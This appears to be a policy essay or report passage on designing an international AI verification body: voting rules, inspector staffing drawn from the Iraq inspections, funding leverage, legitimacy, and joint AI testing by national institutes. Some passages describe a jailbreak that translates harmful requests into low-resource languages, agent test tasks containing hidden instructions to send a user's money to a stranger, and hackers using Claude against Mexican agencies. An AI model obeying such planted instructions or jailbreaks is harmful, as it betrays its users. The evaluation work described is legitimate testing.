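35 × 2/3 = 23.3, so 24 votes pass a decision

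35 − 24 + 1 = 12, so 12 votes block it

A permanent seat does not carry a veto. The ten permanent members could block a finding with the votes of two elected members, but would need the votes of 14 to pass one. The elected members could outvote all ten permanent members if at least 24 of the 25 voted together.

A united group of ten would still be hard to outvote. Suppose the evidence is strong, and each elected member votes to find a breach with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If all ten permanent members are opposed, at least 24 of the 25 elected members must vote in favour, which has a 27% chance of happening. If the permanent members split evenly, 19 elected votes are enough, and the chance rises to 99%. Some elected members would also follow a powerful ally, which would lower the odds of finding a breach further.

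The more likely problem is that the United States and China would each lead a separate group, since they would seldom lead one together. If each could count on 12 votes, including its own vote, the council could never find against either country or any state that either wanted to protect.

Under this rule, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Board's vote to report Iran would have failed by one, because 23 of 35 is just short of two-thirds, even though only three states opposed it. If the council counted only votes for and against, 18 of those 26 votes would have been enough. But if most members abstained, a handful could find a state non-compliant. A reasonable compromise would require two-thirds of those voting and at least 18 votes in favour, a majority of all the seats.

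Starting an inspection should be much easier than finding a state in breach. Under the OPCW's rule for challenge inspections, 27 of the 35 members would have to vote to stop one, so nine members could ensure it went ahead by abstaining. A state with many friends might then escape condemnation but would still have to let the inspectors in.

Requiring every member of a large council to agree would be a mistake. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and sensitive technology, decides by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has used this rule to hinder updates to the list of controlled goods.

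The designers would also have to choose the ten permanent members. The United States and China are obvious choices, but the other eight would come from countries that together hold only 18% of the world's AI compute, and a few new data centres could change their order. The designers should therefore write a formula into the treaty and reapply it every two years or so, because a state about to lose its seat is unlikely to help pass an amendment. Finding a formula will be difficult. An IAEA working group tested six formulas in 1988 and, as Mayhew recounts, concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. A formula based on compute alone would probably leave out the Netherlands, even though no one can make the most advanced chips without Dutch machines.

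### Lent inspectors and employed inspectors in Iraq

However the council votes, it depends on the people who write the reports. The UN tried two ways of staffing its inspections in Iraq.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM weapons experts, and usually kept paying them, because it had to start within weeks and very few people outside those governments knew how to recognise a nerve-agent plant or a missile workshop. The United States also provided a U-2 spy plane.

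UNSCOM used this borrowed skill to supervise the destruction of more than 480,000 litres of chemical agents. Its inspectors also noticed that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have needed. In 1995, after years of denials, Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons.

But the lent experts also worked for their own governments. Iraq accused them of spying, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. By then the inspectors had left, just before American and British air strikes in December 1998, and Iraq never let UNSCOM return. Iraq had obstructed the inspectors from the beginning to hide its weapons, so the spying was certainly not the only cause of the breakdown. But the spying gave Iraq a justified complaint and made UNSCOM harder for other governments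 to defend.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. UNMOVIC's inspectors worked for the UN and could not take instructions from their governments, and the IAEA's statute has the same rule for its staff. National intelligence agencies could give UNMOVIC information but were not supposed to receive any in return.

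When UNMOVIC replaced UNSCOM, many of UNSCOM's veterans did not move to the new organisation. UNMOVIC had to recruit and train replacements, whom critics in the United States called too inexperienced. It had more than two years to prepare because Iraq kept its inspectors out until November 2002. An AI body that started during a crisis might not have that long.

UNMOVIC made 731 inspections in less than four months. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The United States and Britain nevertheless decided that Iraq was in breach, and in March 2003 they invaded without the Security Council's agreement. An American-led search after the invasion found no such stockpiles either, so the supposedly inexperienced inspectors had been right. Independent staff can make a report more reliable, but they cannot stop a powerful state from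 acting before the official verdict.

### What the largest contributors can do

UNMOVIC got its money from a 0.8% share of the revenue from Iraq's oil sales under a UN programme, so it did not have to ask donors to cover salaries. Most verification bodies instead depend on contributions from their members, and the richest members pay most.

The IAEA's members set their shares of its budget according to UN principles. On the UN's scale for 2025–27, the United States pays 22% and China 20%. Under the IAEA's statute, a member normally loses its vote once it owes two years of contributions. A state responsible for 22% of the budget could therefore withhold almost 44% of one year's budget and still vote on whether it had broken the rules.

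Large contributors have used this leverage. In 2001 the United States stopped paying for the CTBTO's preparations for on-site inspections but kept paying for the sensors. It valued the data but did not intend to ratify the treaty. The following year it set out to remove the OPCW's Director-General, José Bustani, and members worried that the organisation would lose its largest contributor if he stayed. American officials accused him of mismanagement, while Bustani said they objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he did not get his job back.

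In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, the states on the Executive Council pay the regular budget and decide how to divide it. This is fair in that the states with the most power also pay, but it does little to reduce their leverage, because a council member that expected an unwelcome finding could still stop paying.

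If a state paying 22% of the budget left, a reserve fund equal to one year's budget would cover the gap for about four and a half years. A small charge on AI chips would help more, and would resemble UNMOVIC's share of the oil money. A 0.1% charge on the $120 billion of replacement chips in the earlier example would raise $120 million, roughly the scale of the IAEA's regular safeguards budget. Chip makers could pay the body directly, but the governments of the countries where they operate would first have to allow it, and could later withdraw permission.

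### Finding impartial judges of AI

An AI verification body would face much the same staffing problem as UNSCOM. Chatham House, a London think tank, says private companies control most technical evaluation of AI models, apart from a handful of AI security institutes. Government agencies cannot hire enough specialists to match the companies, and often have to rely on what developers report about themselves. The British government committed £100 million over two years when it founded its institute in 2023, which Chatham House says is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

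The quickest way to staff an AI verification body would therefore be to borrow evaluators from the states and companies with the most to gain or lose. Company employees bring conflicts of interest that UNSCOM's experts mostly did not have. An evaluator on loan from a developer may own shares in it and expect to return to it, and would see its competitors' methods while on loan. They might be too lenient with their employer or too harsh on a rival. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also warns of industry capture, in which companies gradually gain control of the AI governance institution meant to oversee them.

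The obvious safeguard is to bar evaluators from cases that involve their own country or employer, but the pool is so small that the United States and China could each be judged mostly by the other's experts. Suppose there are 100 qualified evaluators, of whom 60 are American, 25 are Chinese and 15 come from elsewhere. American cases would be left with 40 evaluators, 25 of them Chinese, and Chinese cases with 75, 60 of them American. Excluding the rival's citizens as well would leave only 15 people for all American and Chinese cases.

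Mixed teams seem more practical. An American and a Chinese evaluator could work under a leader from a third country, and each could attach a dissenting opinion to the report. The council would at least know which facts both sides accepted. In a difficult case, however, the two evaluators might repeat their governments' positions.

The body could also make its staff sell their shares in AI companies and wait two years before working for a company they had inspected. These rules would discourage favours, but also applicants, because two years is a long time to be away from frontier AI. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a body with a constructive purpose would attract better specialists than one that only polices. They cite the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which made the same argument about nuclear inspectors. An AI body could, for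 example, do safety research alongside its inspections. It should be more careful about promoting AI, since that might make it hesitate to find fault with the technology.

A body might do best to combine the two approaches used in Iraq. It could borrow company specialists to design tests and build practice models, work in which they would see few secrets, and use only its own employees to inspect developers and write the reports. But a specialist who designed a test could tell colleagues at their company how to pass it, so the permanent staff would have to change the tests before using them.

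None of these safeguards would stop the council from ignoring a good report, but a deadline might. If the council had not voted within, say, 30 days, the inspectors' factual findings could go to every member automatically, with trade secrets removed. Governments could still decline to act, but a few members could no longer keep the findings from the rest for 15 months.

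## Winning acceptance from states that hold no technical task

Sending the inspectors' findings to every member would stop a few states from hiding them, but most members could not check the findings themselves. A government without laboratories, intelligence satellites or AI developers would have to rely on governments that have them. If it distrusts those governments, it can keep trading with a violator or stop cooperating altogether.

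The World Health Organization (WHO) faced this problem with influenza. Countries send virus samples to a few specialist centres, mostly in rich countries, which analyse them and help to choose the strains for vaccines. Around the start of 2007 Indonesia, then the country with the most human deaths from bird flu, stopped sending its samples. It objected that foreign companies were using them to make vaccines it could not afford. WHO's members took until 2011 to agree on a remedy, under which companies that benefit from the sample-sharing network help to pay for it and promise some of their products for poorer countries.

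Indonesia took no part in the specialist work, but the specialists needed its samples. An AI body might similarly depend on a state with no AI industry if smuggled chips pass through one of its ports.

### Fair procedures and good results

A body has procedural legitimacy when states accept it because of how it decides, and performance legitimacy when they accept it because of what it achieves. A state might accept an unwelcome finding, for example, because it helped elect the council that issued the finding, or because the inspectors have usually been right. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf drew a similar distinction between "input" and "output" legitimacy.

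Good performance is unusually hard to see in verification. When inspections deter a state from cheating, there is nothing to observe, but a violation the inspectors missed can become widely known. A body could partly solve this by planting practice violations and publishing how many its inspectors found, since any government can understand a score such as 27 out of 30.

Most research on what makes people accept international organisations relies on surveys. *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg, 2019) reports an experiment in four countries, in which people read varying descriptions of organisations working on the economy, security and climate change. Some descriptions concerned procedures, such as who could take part in decisions, and others concerned results, such as how well the organisation solved problems.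 Both affected how legitimate people thought the organisations were, and people valued expertise and fairness as well as democracy. A wider range of qualities mattered for economic organisations than for security or climate ones. AI verification involves both trade and security, so it is hard to say which pattern it would follow, but relying only on inspectors' skill would probably be a mistake.

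Governments decide whether to join, so the opinions of influential people may matter more than the public's. *Explaining Elite Perceptions of Legitimacy in Global Governance* (Verhaegen, Scholte and Tallberg, 2021) reports a survey of 860 people in leading positions about the International Criminal Court, the International Monetary Fund and the UN climate convention. People who were more satisfied with an organisation's democracy, effectiveness and fairness also considered it more legitimate. This is only a correlation, and someone who already likes an organisation may rate everything about it highly.

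People also form opinions from what others tell them. In *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2021), Dellmuth and Tallberg showed praise or criticism of five organisations to almost 10,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States. Criticism had more effect than praise, and messages from governments and civil society groups had more effect than messages from the organisations themselves. It did not matter much whether a message was about procedures or results. A verification body would therefore do better to let sceptical governments watch its work, and hope they tell their citizens it was fair, than to try to repair its reputation with press releases. It could also let civil society groups watch. Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer found in survey experiments published in 2013 that involving such groups in environmental governance could increase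 public support for it.

These studies measured opinions rather than obedience. In one of the best-known studies of obedience, the American psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts in 1984, and about half of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities legitimate were more likely to say that they obeyed the law. Their view of the authorities depended more on whether they had been treated fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted. These findings may not fully apply to governments, because a government accused of breaking a treaty has much more at stake than a driver with a speeding ticket. But a fair procedure should at least make it easier for a government to explain to its citizens why it accepted a decision it disliked.

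### Believing a result without a laboratory

A state that cannot analyse the evidence can still ask who agrees with the analysis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neutral state thinks there is a 20% chance that an accused state broke the rules. A laboratory in a rival country then reports a breach. The neutral state expects that laboratory to report a breach 90% of the time if there was one, but also 40% of the time if there was not, because it is biased. The chance of a breach rises only to

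(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.36

Now suppose a team from uninvolved countries, working independently, also reports a breach. The neutral state expects this team to report 80% of real breaches and to make a false accusation 5% of the time. The chance of a breach rises to

(0.36 × 0.8) / (0.36 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.05) = 0.90

The neutral state got from 36% to 90% without examining any evidence. It only needed to know how the two teams tend to behave. Agreement from the accused state's own laboratory would be even more convincing, but a body could not count on it.

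The calculation assumes that the neutral state knows the uninvolved team's error rates and believes that the team was free to disagree. Publishing test results would help the state learn the error rates. To show that the team was free to disagree, the body would have to tell members how it chose the analysts and who paid them, and publish any dissent. Procedural legitimacy therefore has some practical value, because a state that distrusts the procedure has little reason to change its beliefs when it sees the result.

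### Who has been missing from AI governance

Many governments have had little chance to build this sort of trust. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. It found that 118 of the UN's 193 members were party to none of them. These included 48 of 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of 23 in the Eastern European group and none of the 29 in the Western group.

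In the same count, seven states were party to every initiative, but one was a statement by the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, so no other state could have been party to all seven initiatives. The sample also leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two UN resolutions from 2024. The figure of 118 is still a fair measure of exclusion from the smaller groups, where much of the early discussion of AI safety took place.

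It is also somewhat out of date. The UN held a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members. But a seat at a two-day discussion is much less than a vote on rules, and Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that the dialogue cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China.

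Technical capacity is harder to share than seats. Shortly before the November 2026 summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said, citing the World Bank, that high-income countries had 500 incident-response teams and low-income countries had only six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) states that high-income countries host more than 500 computer security teams, while only six low-income countries have a team that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association. This compares a number of teams with a number of countries, and it leaves out teams in low-income countries that never joined the association. These teams respond to cyberattacks in general and do not test AI models.

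Regional figures make a fairer comparison and still show a large gap. In 2024, only five of 22 countries in Western and Central Africa and ten of 26 in Eastern and Southern Africa had at least one working team, according to the World Bank (2025). Together, that is 15 of 48, or 31%. Most of the others would struggle to investigate an AI-enabled attack on their own hospitals, let alone check an inspector's report on a foreign data centre.

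### Two votes at the UN

UN votes give some idea of what governments without much AI want, but they are easy to misread. In late November 2026 the General Assembly's economic committee, which includes all UN members, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions according to the UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian news reports counted 42 abstentions, but the press release is the better source.

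Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea sponsored the draft with Russia, and Brazil, China and India voted for it. The draft supports the UN's role in discussing civilian AI, calls for wider access to the technology for developing countries, and opposes letting a few companies and states monopolise it. The United States and the European Union objected. Russian coverage attributes much of the Western resistance to the passages on sharing technology. The full General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

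The supporters made up 41% of the UN's membership, far from a global mandate. The vote count also doesn't show how many opponents objected to the text, how many to its sponsor and how many to any UN involvement in the subject. An earlier vote suggests that the sponsor and the details mattered a lot. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI, with only the United States and Paraguay against. AP (2026) reports that European countries voted in favour alongside Russia and China.

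The American objection in February was partly procedural. An American diplomat said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and complained that the panel's selection had not been transparent. Guterres replied that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian member. Even the state with the most AI compute therefore cared how the experts were chosen, although a more open selection would probably not have changed its vote.

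### What each remedy would cost

A verification body can give members that hold no technical task a larger role in several ways. The drawbacks in this table are inferences from how each way would work.

| Remedy | Speed | Secrecy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assembly of all members above a small technical council | Slows rules and budgets, but not urgent cases | Little cost if evidence stays with the council | Little effect |
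| Rotating council seats | New members need time to learn | More officials see evidence over the years | Lower if newcomers judge technical questions |
| Regional test centres | Years to set up | More sites to protect | Spreads specialists thinly at first |
| A right to see reports | Editors need time to remove secrets | The largest cost | Better, if outside readers find mistakes |
| Tests in local languages | Each test takes longer | Little cost | Better |
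| Funded training | No benefit for several years | Trainees learn the methods | Lower while specialists teach, then better |

The IAEA and the OPCW each have an assembly of all members above a smaller board or council. A similar assembly for an AI verification body could approve the budget, elect most of the council and adopt new rules. It should not decide individual cases, because it might meet only once a year and few delegations could evaluate the evidence.

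Rotation sounds generous until someone works out how long the queue is. In the earlier example of a council with ten permanent and 25 elected seats, a body with all 193 UN members would have 183 states sharing the elected seats. If terms last two years, each state gets a turn on average once every

183 / 25 × 2 ≈ 15 years

With only five elected seats, the wait for a seat would be 73 years. The IMF avoids this by letting groups of countries share a seat, so that 25 directors represent all 191 members at any time. Sharing gives every state a director it can take complaints to. But a director who represents 20 governments can cast only one vote, and some of them will often disagree with that vote.

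A state that mainly wants to know whether the council ignored its inspectors needs access to reports more than a seat. But sharing reports more widely makes leaks more likely. If each government independently has a 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99³⁵, or 30%, when 35 council members receive it, and 86% when all 193 governments do. Journalists already tend to obtain the IAEA's confidential reports on Iran within hours of circulation.

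The body should therefore assume that anything it sends to every member will become public. It could send all members a summary of the findings, the methods and the level of confidence, and keep the full version, with the model details, in a secure room. Members outside the council could appoint a few experts to read the full version there and check that the summary represents it fairly. Those members would still have to trust the experts, but they would have chosen them.

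Regional test centres would spread skills and give more governments advisers they know. They would also compete for the same few specialists, and each centre with access to an unreleased model would be another place it could be stolen from. A new centre could begin with models whose developers have published the weights, since anyone can test these without permission. Chatham House notes that many countries must choose between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones, so this work would be useful to them straight away. A centre that did this work well could later apply to test confidential models, and would have to pass the same tests as any other laboratory.

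Language testing is the one remedy where states without an AI industry can offer something the specialists lack, namely people who speak the languages being tested. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), researchers translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, for which AI developers have little training data. By trying several such languages, they got GPT-4 to answer 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. Newer models may do better, but testers need speakers of those languages to find out. Chatham House counts multilingual evaluation among the technical steps that governments could take even while political tensions rise.

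Training is slow and expensive, but without it the other remedies benefit mainly the states that already have experts. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a network for developing skills and a global fund for AI. A body that pays for training should expect companies to hire away some of its best students. In return for the training, it could ask students to work for their governments for a few years, though a government that cannot offer interesting work will probably lose them anyway.

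Delegates from states with no laboratory could do some jobs that need no training. When the body inspects a random sample of data centres, they could draw the names in public. They could also watch inspectors seal the evidence and check that the seals are unbroken when it reaches the analysts. These tasks cost almost nothing and would make it harder for the specialists to choose convenient cases. They would not help anyone judge the analysis itself, so the body should not offer them as a substitute for access to reports.

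### Should every state have a say?

The moral argument for broad membership is that AI can harm people in countries that had no part in building it. The World Bank describes how hackers used Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, to attack Mexican government agencies in late 2025. The stolen files included voter records and documents linked to 195 million taxpayer records. Governments feel exposed, and according to Gill, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's main week in 2026, compared with three in 2017.

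A state exposed to a risk has a good claim to influence the rules, but exposure does not qualify it to interpret a training record. Similarly, airline passengers have a right to safe aircraft and may reasonably want to know who inspects them, but they should not inspect the engines themselves. Exposed states should therefore vote on how much risk is acceptable and be able to find out whether the inspectors did their job.

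There is also a practical argument for global governance, which the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI says is needed to prevent a race to the bottom and to respond to incidents that cross borders. The United States and China hold 82% of the world's AI compute, so inspecting most other states would change little today, but members still need those states to report smuggled chips, refuse to host banned projects and join in sanctions. Compute may also move to other countries, and it is easier to persuade a country to accept inspections before a foreign company has offered to build a large data centre there.

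Broad membership can cause delays, such as the IAEA's stalled enlargement of its Board, and may bring in governments that want to steal secrets or protect a violator. These are good reasons to keep evidence and urgent decisions from a full assembly, but weaker reasons to exclude states from the body, since a small council can still act quickly for a large membership. Chatham House likewise suggests that smaller coalitions could work on particular problems under the UN dialogue without waiting for the whole membership to agree.

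A state's power to veto depends more on the voting rules than on the number of members. In 1996 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which then had about 60 members and decided by consensus, could not adopt the test-ban treaty because India objected. Australia took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which was three times as large but voted by majority. The Assembly approved the treaty within weeks by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. India still refused to sign, and the Assembly could not make an unwilling state follow the treaty.

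The same limit would apply to an AI assembly. A majority could adopt a rule against American wishes, but if the United States then left, the rule would cover at most 28% of the world's AI compute. The US government has said it will not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments may influence, so it would be unlikely to join an assembly where a simple majority could bind it.

The Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects in developing countries, has a voting rule that might help. If its council cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60% of the participating states and of donors that provide 60% of the money. Suppose an AI assembly used this rule, and the United States paid 22% of the budget and China 20%, as they do at the UN. If both opposed a decision, it would fail because the other members would provide only 58% of the money. If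 only one opposed it, the others would provide at least 78%, and the decision could pass. Poorer states could also block a decision if more than 40% of the members voted against it. The United States might still object to a rule that let China and most other states outvote it, but it could block a decision with several allies that together paid more than 18% of the budget.

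## How national AI institutes have shared out testing

Ten governments already share out some of the testing of frontier AI, although no assembly has yet adopted rules for the technology. Their institutes work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which does not include China. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

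Governments agreed to create the network at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it took its present name, which drops the word "safety". The change probably made membership more comfortable for governments that disagree about regulation. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the network's new focus on the science of evaluation. Two institutes can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without agreeing on how much is acceptable. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, had already advised the network to leave decisions about acceptable risk to others.

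The UK is the network's coordinator for 2026 and leads the drafting of its guidance. The network had no secretariat when it began, so the British and American institutes did most of the organising.

The members conduct joint measurements rather than verification. They have not agreed on a rule that a state or developer could break, no treaty obliges developers to give them access, and nobody has to decide what a bad result means. But they have had to divide technical work and compare the results, as a verification body would.

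### Three joint exercises

The network has run three joint testing exercises. European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) gives the places and dates.

| Exercise | Who led | Who ran the tests | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2024 | United States, UK, Singapore | The same three | One model on maths, reading and 14 languages |
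| Paris, February 2025 | Singapore | Singapore in ten languages; Australia and Japan repeated one each | Two models on harmful requests |
| Vancouver, July 2025 | Singapore for fraud and leaks; UK for cybersecurity | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; three members for cybersecurity | AI agents that use tools |

In the first exercise, three teams tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, on public sets of questions. They knew some questions were too easy to reveal much about the model. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the purpose was to explore the problems of joint testing.

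On school maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their scores differed by more than five percentage points. They shared their code and traced the gap to different limits on the length of the model's answers and different ways of extracting the final answer. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

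The teams got different scores on the reading test, and debugging could not close the gap because they had deliberately written different prompts. Scores are out of 100 and fall when an answer leaves out correct words or adds wrong ones. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. The Singaporean team included four examples, and the model scored 77.5. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent more time improving its instructions, and the model scored 82.7.

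If a treaty had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80, the American result would have triggered them but the British and Singaporean results would not, even though none of the teams had made a mistake. Members of a verification body would have to agree beforehand how hard testers should try to bring out a model's best performance. Testers should probably try very hard when the ability is dangerous, because someone who wants to misuse the model will try hard too.

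The American team also ran a test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team's examples of step-by-step reasoning were all in English, so the test itself may have caused some of the difference. The three institutes concluded that they needed help from native speakers.

### Dividing the work by language

The second exercise used that help. Nine members took part, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The United States, which had helped lead the first exercise, did not take part.

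The institutes started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). They produced over 6,000 translations in nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore then gave the prompts to two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and sent the responses to the other institutes. Each institute had people check the responses in one to three languages. A third model graded the same responses so the institutes could compare its grades with the human ones.

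Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, even in widely used languages such as Mandarin and Japanese, but every language stayed within about 10–15% of the English result. That gap is much smaller than in the 2023 attack on GPT-4, where the attackers could keep switching languages until one worked. Protection was weakest against jailbreaking and strongest for intellectual property. In some languages the models began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions, so a tester who read only the first sentence would have recorded a refusal. The AI judge was useful for a first pass, but people still had to check the subtler cases.

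Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. The results come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few human reviewers. Replication also declined as the exercise grew. Three teams had run the maths and reading tests in 2024, but in the second exercise another member repeated the tests only in Mandarin and Japanese. Australia and Japan did these repeat runs to see whether a different computing set-up would change the answers.

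This division of labour gave members very different amounts of control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classes Kenya's part as "extractive collaboration". Kenya checked and analysed the Kiswahili responses, but it did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the tests, and the records show no right to do so. The criticism is fair about the choice of models and measures. It is weaker about repetition, because the models were downloadable and Singapore put the prompts and measures on its open testing platform, Moonshot. Kenya could have repeated the tests without anyone's permission, though it would have needed computers and staff.

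### Dividing the work by risk

In the third exercise, members also contributed some of the test material. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks, half about fraud and half about leaks of sensitive information. Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks and the tools the agents would need for them. France contributed an existing test environment that supplied another 13.

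Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap. For example, an agent might open a file for its user and find a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or receive a list of posts to publish, one of which contained a password. The tools only simulated these actions, so a failure could not hurt anyone. Refusing a harmless task also counted as a failure, because otherwise a model that refused everything would have looked perfectly safe.

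Singapore tested two models as agents, one large and closed, the other smaller and downloadable, in English and eight other languages. Two other models judged the results first, and human reviewers could see their verdicts. This saved time but made the human review less independent, since a tired reviewer might have accepted a verdict that sounded convincing. A verification body should hide the AI's verdict until the human reviewer has written their own.

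The UK led the cybersecurity tests, and the EU's AI Office was one of the three members that ran them. The testers also examined how bugs in their virtual machines and variations in the prompts affected the results. The European Commission concluded from this exercise, as the three institutes had from the first, that small changes in a test's design can change the results significantly.

Members also shared out the work within their own countries. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists five organisations that provided expertise, including a national research agency's data group, a university institute and specialist security companies. A government can therefore take part without employing every expert. The department also names Japan as a leader of the exercise, whereas Seah and colleagues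 name only Singapore and the UK.

Unlike the OPCW's tests of chemical laboratories, these exercises did not decide who was qualified for real work. No institute was graded, and none lost a task because its results differed from the others'. That probably made it easier for the teams to admit errors and share code.

### What the members agreed in Seoul

At their San Diego meeting in December 2025, the members agreed on some basic principles. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, check for errors and state how uncertain the results are. Five questions remained open:

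- Should every test rest on a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm?
- What should evaluators do first when money and time are short?
- Which details should they publish?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should evaluators test a complete AI system, as opposed to the model inside it?

The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members had completed their first guide to best practice, an advisory document for independent evaluators. The guide covers choosing benchmarks, making settings and scoring comparable, bringing out a model's full ability, and keeping logs that help to find bugs. Much of it deals directly with the problems that made the three teams disagree in 2024. The members took about 20 months to get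 from that disagreement to a common guide.

Three members published their own answers to the open questions. Singapore's institute discussed how to test complete systems in realistic conditions. France's institute addressed limited resources, and recommended first asking which decision a result could change, then running a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible but withholding sensitive details of cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear tests and of jailbreaking methods.

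The Canadian position is sensible, but it would make verification harder because members would share least about the tests that matter most to a treaty. States outside a small group would again have to take the results on trust. The members have not yet agreed how flexible templates should be or whether every test needs a theory of harm. They plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

### Access that one government can withdraw

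The first two exercises used only models that anyone could download. Testing a frontier model before its release requires access from the developer, and companies have given this access to individual institutes, not to the network. In 2024, Adan and colleagues advised keeping it that way, because the information is highly sensitive, some members might not protect it well, and the network cannot put pressure on a company. The American and British governments can, because the main developers operate in their countries.

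The other members therefore depend on what those two institutes learn and choose to pass on. Adan and colleagues suggest sharing some results for this reason, though they note that companies may be less willing to allow tests if the results will be widely shared.

In September 2026 the UK institute lost part of its access to new models. Henry de Zoete, its director, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not provided its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. According to a 24 September Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, this was because the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI,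 Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The request for an American review first was not a legal ban, but Anthropic appears to have followed it. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model. The institute had, however, already tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. This argument is reasonable, since a government would want to fix any weaknesses a new model can find in its networks before anyone else tries the model. But it could also justify almost any delay, and the government making it would decide when the delay ended.

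The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to a Reuters story in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the restored access the next day, 18 days after Politico's report. The Telegraph wrote that he had lobbied for the change. Narayan gave some of the credit to a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III, a kind of royal support that few of the network's other members could draw on.

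In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan was confident that the UK would test the latest models but admitted that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The UK has the best-funded government institute of its kind and is a close American ally. If its access to models depends on goodwill, an institute in a country less friendly to the US has little chance of keeping access.

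More institutes would not have solved this problem, because a government that withholds a model from one foreign partner for security reasons would probably withhold it from ten. Nor would a clear division of tasks, since everyone already knew that the UK institute tested frontier models. A treaty that guaranteed access would have to bind the developer's home government as well as the developer. It could still let that government examine the model first, but only for a fixed period of perhaps two weeks, and it could forbid the developer to release the model until the international testers had also had time to examine it.

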